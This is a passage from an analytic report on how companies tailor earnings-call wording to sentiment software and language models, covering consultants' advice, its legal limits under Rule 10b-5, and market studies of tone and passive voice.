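Companies were testing scripts on sentiment software before large language models became common. IR Magazine's *How AI can help you prepare your earnings transcript* (2018) describes how the investor-relations team at Sun Life Financial, a Canadian insurer, began doing this after hearing that the investment manager BlackRock analysed the sentiment of earnings calls. The team ran its prepared remarks through IBM's Watson tone analyser, which labelled passages with terms such as fearful, confident and tentative.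 It flagged much of the text as fearful because insurers routinely discuss risk and death. The team therefore also ran competitors' transcripts through the tool to learn which words were normal for the industry.

Cao and colleagues give another example from Man Group, an investment firm that uses software to read company text. Its chief executive, Luke Ellis, took coaching to speak about his own company without using words that algorithms might mark down.

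This research has become part of the advice companies receive. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2021) presented the findings of *When a machine is listening, CEOs talk differently* to investor-relations staff. The communications firm FGS Global later gave its own guide almost the same title, *How to Write When a Machine is Listening*. The guide advises companies to keep good and bad news far apart, repeat the good news, and check how software scored their past transcripts. It also lists words to use, such as "growth" and "strengthen", and words to avoid, such as "challenge", "headwinds" and "uncertainty".

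One of FGS Global's examples comes from Tesla's earnings call for the second quarter of 2022, when Elon Musk described "supply chain hell for several years" and praised the team that had coped with it. FGS Global suggests that the chief executive praise the team and the finance chief mention the problems separately.

IR Impact's *Anatomy of the modern earnings call* (2026) gives similar advice for the question-and-answer session. It was written by employees of Alexandria Technology, which sells sentiment analysis both to investors and to the companies those investors analyse. The article warns executives not to repeat an analyst's negative phrasing. If an analyst asks about "meaningful deterioration in enterprise demand", an executive who answers that there has been "some deterioration" puts the word in the transcript a second time. The article also recommends opening with a favourable point,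 ending with what the company is doing, and checking how often negative words occur across all planned answers.

The authors deny that this is spin and say that every suggested answer discloses the same facts as the one it replaces, but some of their examples don't. One replaces "Demand weakened due to macro pressure and customer caution" with nearly the opposite claim, that demand in the core business "stayed resilient". Another calls pressure on profit margins "temporary", which the original didn't. FGS Global's model answer has a milder version of the problem. It is supposed to make the same points as the original, but it leaves out inflation, rising interest rates and low consumer confidence.

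These pages are good evidence that companies can buy help with writing for machines and that some have tried it, but they contain no test of whether the advice works. Neither adviser publishes sentiment scores for the original and rewritten passages, and both have services to sell. The advisers also disagree on vocabulary. Alexandria's suggested answer about margins contains "headwinds", which is on FGS Global's list of words to avoid. FGS Global's own rewrite keeps the phrase "Despite these challenges".

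### Which readers the advice suits

The advice mixes techniques that suit different kinds of software. The table gives the effects expected from how each kind of software works and from the experiments on related changes. Nobody seems to have tested these particular techniques.

| Advice | Sentiment dictionary | Contextual classifier that labels sentences | Language model that reads the whole text |
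|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid certain words | Works if the words are on the list | May work for words with strong associations | Probably matters less |
| Split good and bad news into separate sentences | No effect on the document's total | May turn one negative sentence into one positive and one negative | Uncertain, since the model still sees both |
| Don't repeat the analyst's negative words | Lowers the count | May improve the answer's label | Limited, if the question is also in the text |
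| Repeat good news | Dilutes the negative words | Adds positive sentences | Untested, but repeating a risk had only a small effect |
| Open with a favourable point | No effect | Little effect on the sentences that follow | Could work, as models gave weight to an opening analyst rating |

Most of the advice therefore looks best suited to dictionaries and sentence classifiers. Alexandria's article names the Loughran-McDonald dictionary as a tool that many institutions use, so the advice may be sensible for the investors that companies face now. FGS Global's list is slightly more advanced than a plain dictionary. It treats "increase" as good in general but bad next to "costs", which requires software that looks at neighbouring words.

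The suggestion to put the favourable point first is the most likely to still work on newer models. Alexandria argues that AI summaries emphasise opening statements. Hu and Zhao's results with false ratings are consistent with this, although they didn't test the same sentence elsewhere in the report.

Other parts of the advice could backfire when a language model analyses questions and answers together. If an executive responds to a question about falling demand by talking about "execution", the model may classify the answer as evasive. IR Impact itself cites Stanford research in which evasive answers predicted missed earnings targets and lower returns. It also cites a 2025 study in which share prices did worse around earnings announcements when executives on the same call differed more in tone. FGS Global's advice to have the chief executive deliver the good news and the finance chief the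 bad news would widen that difference.

Testing drafts may help a company more than general tips. Alexandria supplies both companies and investors, so a company that buys its scores may be testing its drafts on software that its own investors use.

### Where the law draws the line

US law gives companies a lot of room to word true statements favourably. Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements of material fact, meaning facts that would matter to a reasonable investor. It also forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes a statement misleading, but it doesn't require a neutral tone. Courts usually dismiss claims over vague praise such as "we are well positioned", on the grounds that a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on it. A separate provision protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings.

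A company can therefore lawfully write "The net result was minus $40 million, against minus $30 million" if the figures are right, even if the wording leads a classifier to miss the loss. The legal test is how a reasonable investor would understand the statement, and a person can see that the loss grew. Writing "Demand stayed resilient" is riskier if the company knows demand has weakened. Leaving out the weakness may not be safe either, because the rules for MD&A require companies to discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), however, the Supreme Court held that private investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure silence, though they can still sue over half-truths.

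The risk of a lawsuit seems to restrain companies. Cao and colleagues compared the quarter of companies whose industries had the highest predicted litigation risk with the rest. After 2011, the high-risk group shifted away from the new list's words, relative to the Harvard list's, 40% less than the other companies did. But those industries may differ in other ways, such as having more bad news that they must describe in standard legal terms.

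### When share prices follow the wording

Share prices offer some evidence on whether favourable language persuades investors, but they reflect trades by people, dictionary-based programs and language models together. Neither the market studies nor the studies of how companies write separate language models from other readers.

Investors sometimes seem to overreact at first to an upbeat tone in company filings. US companies use Form 8-K to report news between their regular reports, and its "other events" item is for news that no other item requires. Companies have a lot of freedom over what to put there and how to describe it. Research has found that the share price tends to reverse after upbeat filings under this item, which is consistent with an initial overreaction to the tone, although a short burst of buying for other reasons could also produce a reversal.

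Investors can also make the opposite mistake and discount good news because of how executives describe it. In *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 105,642 earnings calls by 4,945 US companies from 2008 to 2024. They measured the share of sentences in the question-and-answer session that were in the passive voice. A passive sentence such as "The forecast was revised" leaves out who revised it, unlike "We revised the forecast". A rule-based program identified the passive sentences, which made up 6.5% of the average session.

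The researchers sorted the calls into fifths by earnings surprise, and again by use of the passive voice. In the fifth where earnings beat forecasts by the most, share prices rose on the day by 4.38% relative to similar companies when executives used the passive least, but by only 2.74% when they used it most. This gap of 1.64 percentage points closed completely over the next quarter, so the weaker initial reaction to passive wording looks like a mistake.

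By contrast, when earnings fell short of forecasts, passive language made no difference to share prices on the day, but the shares of companies that used more of it did worse over the following 61 trading days. Tao and colleagues suggest that investors concentrated on the bad figures and missed a warning in the language. These effects remained after controlling for sentiment and standard measures of readability.

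This is evidence that grammar is correlated with market reactions, but not that executives used it strategically. Answers to analysts are mostly unscripted, and the passive is sometimes just the accurate choice. A utility whose regulator sets its prices may say that "rates were cut" because the regulator cut them. Utilities used the passive most, at 8.2%, followed by health care at 7.8%. Its use also rose in recessions, when outside events affect more companies. The researchers controlled for sector, but an unmeasured problem could still cause both passive answers and poor returns later.

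The discount on good news also doesn't show that investors noticed the grammar, because they may have reacted to hesitant or evasive answers that happened to contain more passive sentences. Past market data can't separate these explanations, but an experiment that changed only the grammar could, much as Khaybullina separated tone from the earnings surprise.

The results matter for anyone who trains a model on market reactions. If the training target is the return on the day of the call, the model may learn to rate good news lower when it is in the passive voice, and to ignore the passive voice when the news is bad. It would repeat both of the market's apparent mistakes. If the target is the return over the following quarter, the model would learn nearly the reverse from the same calls.
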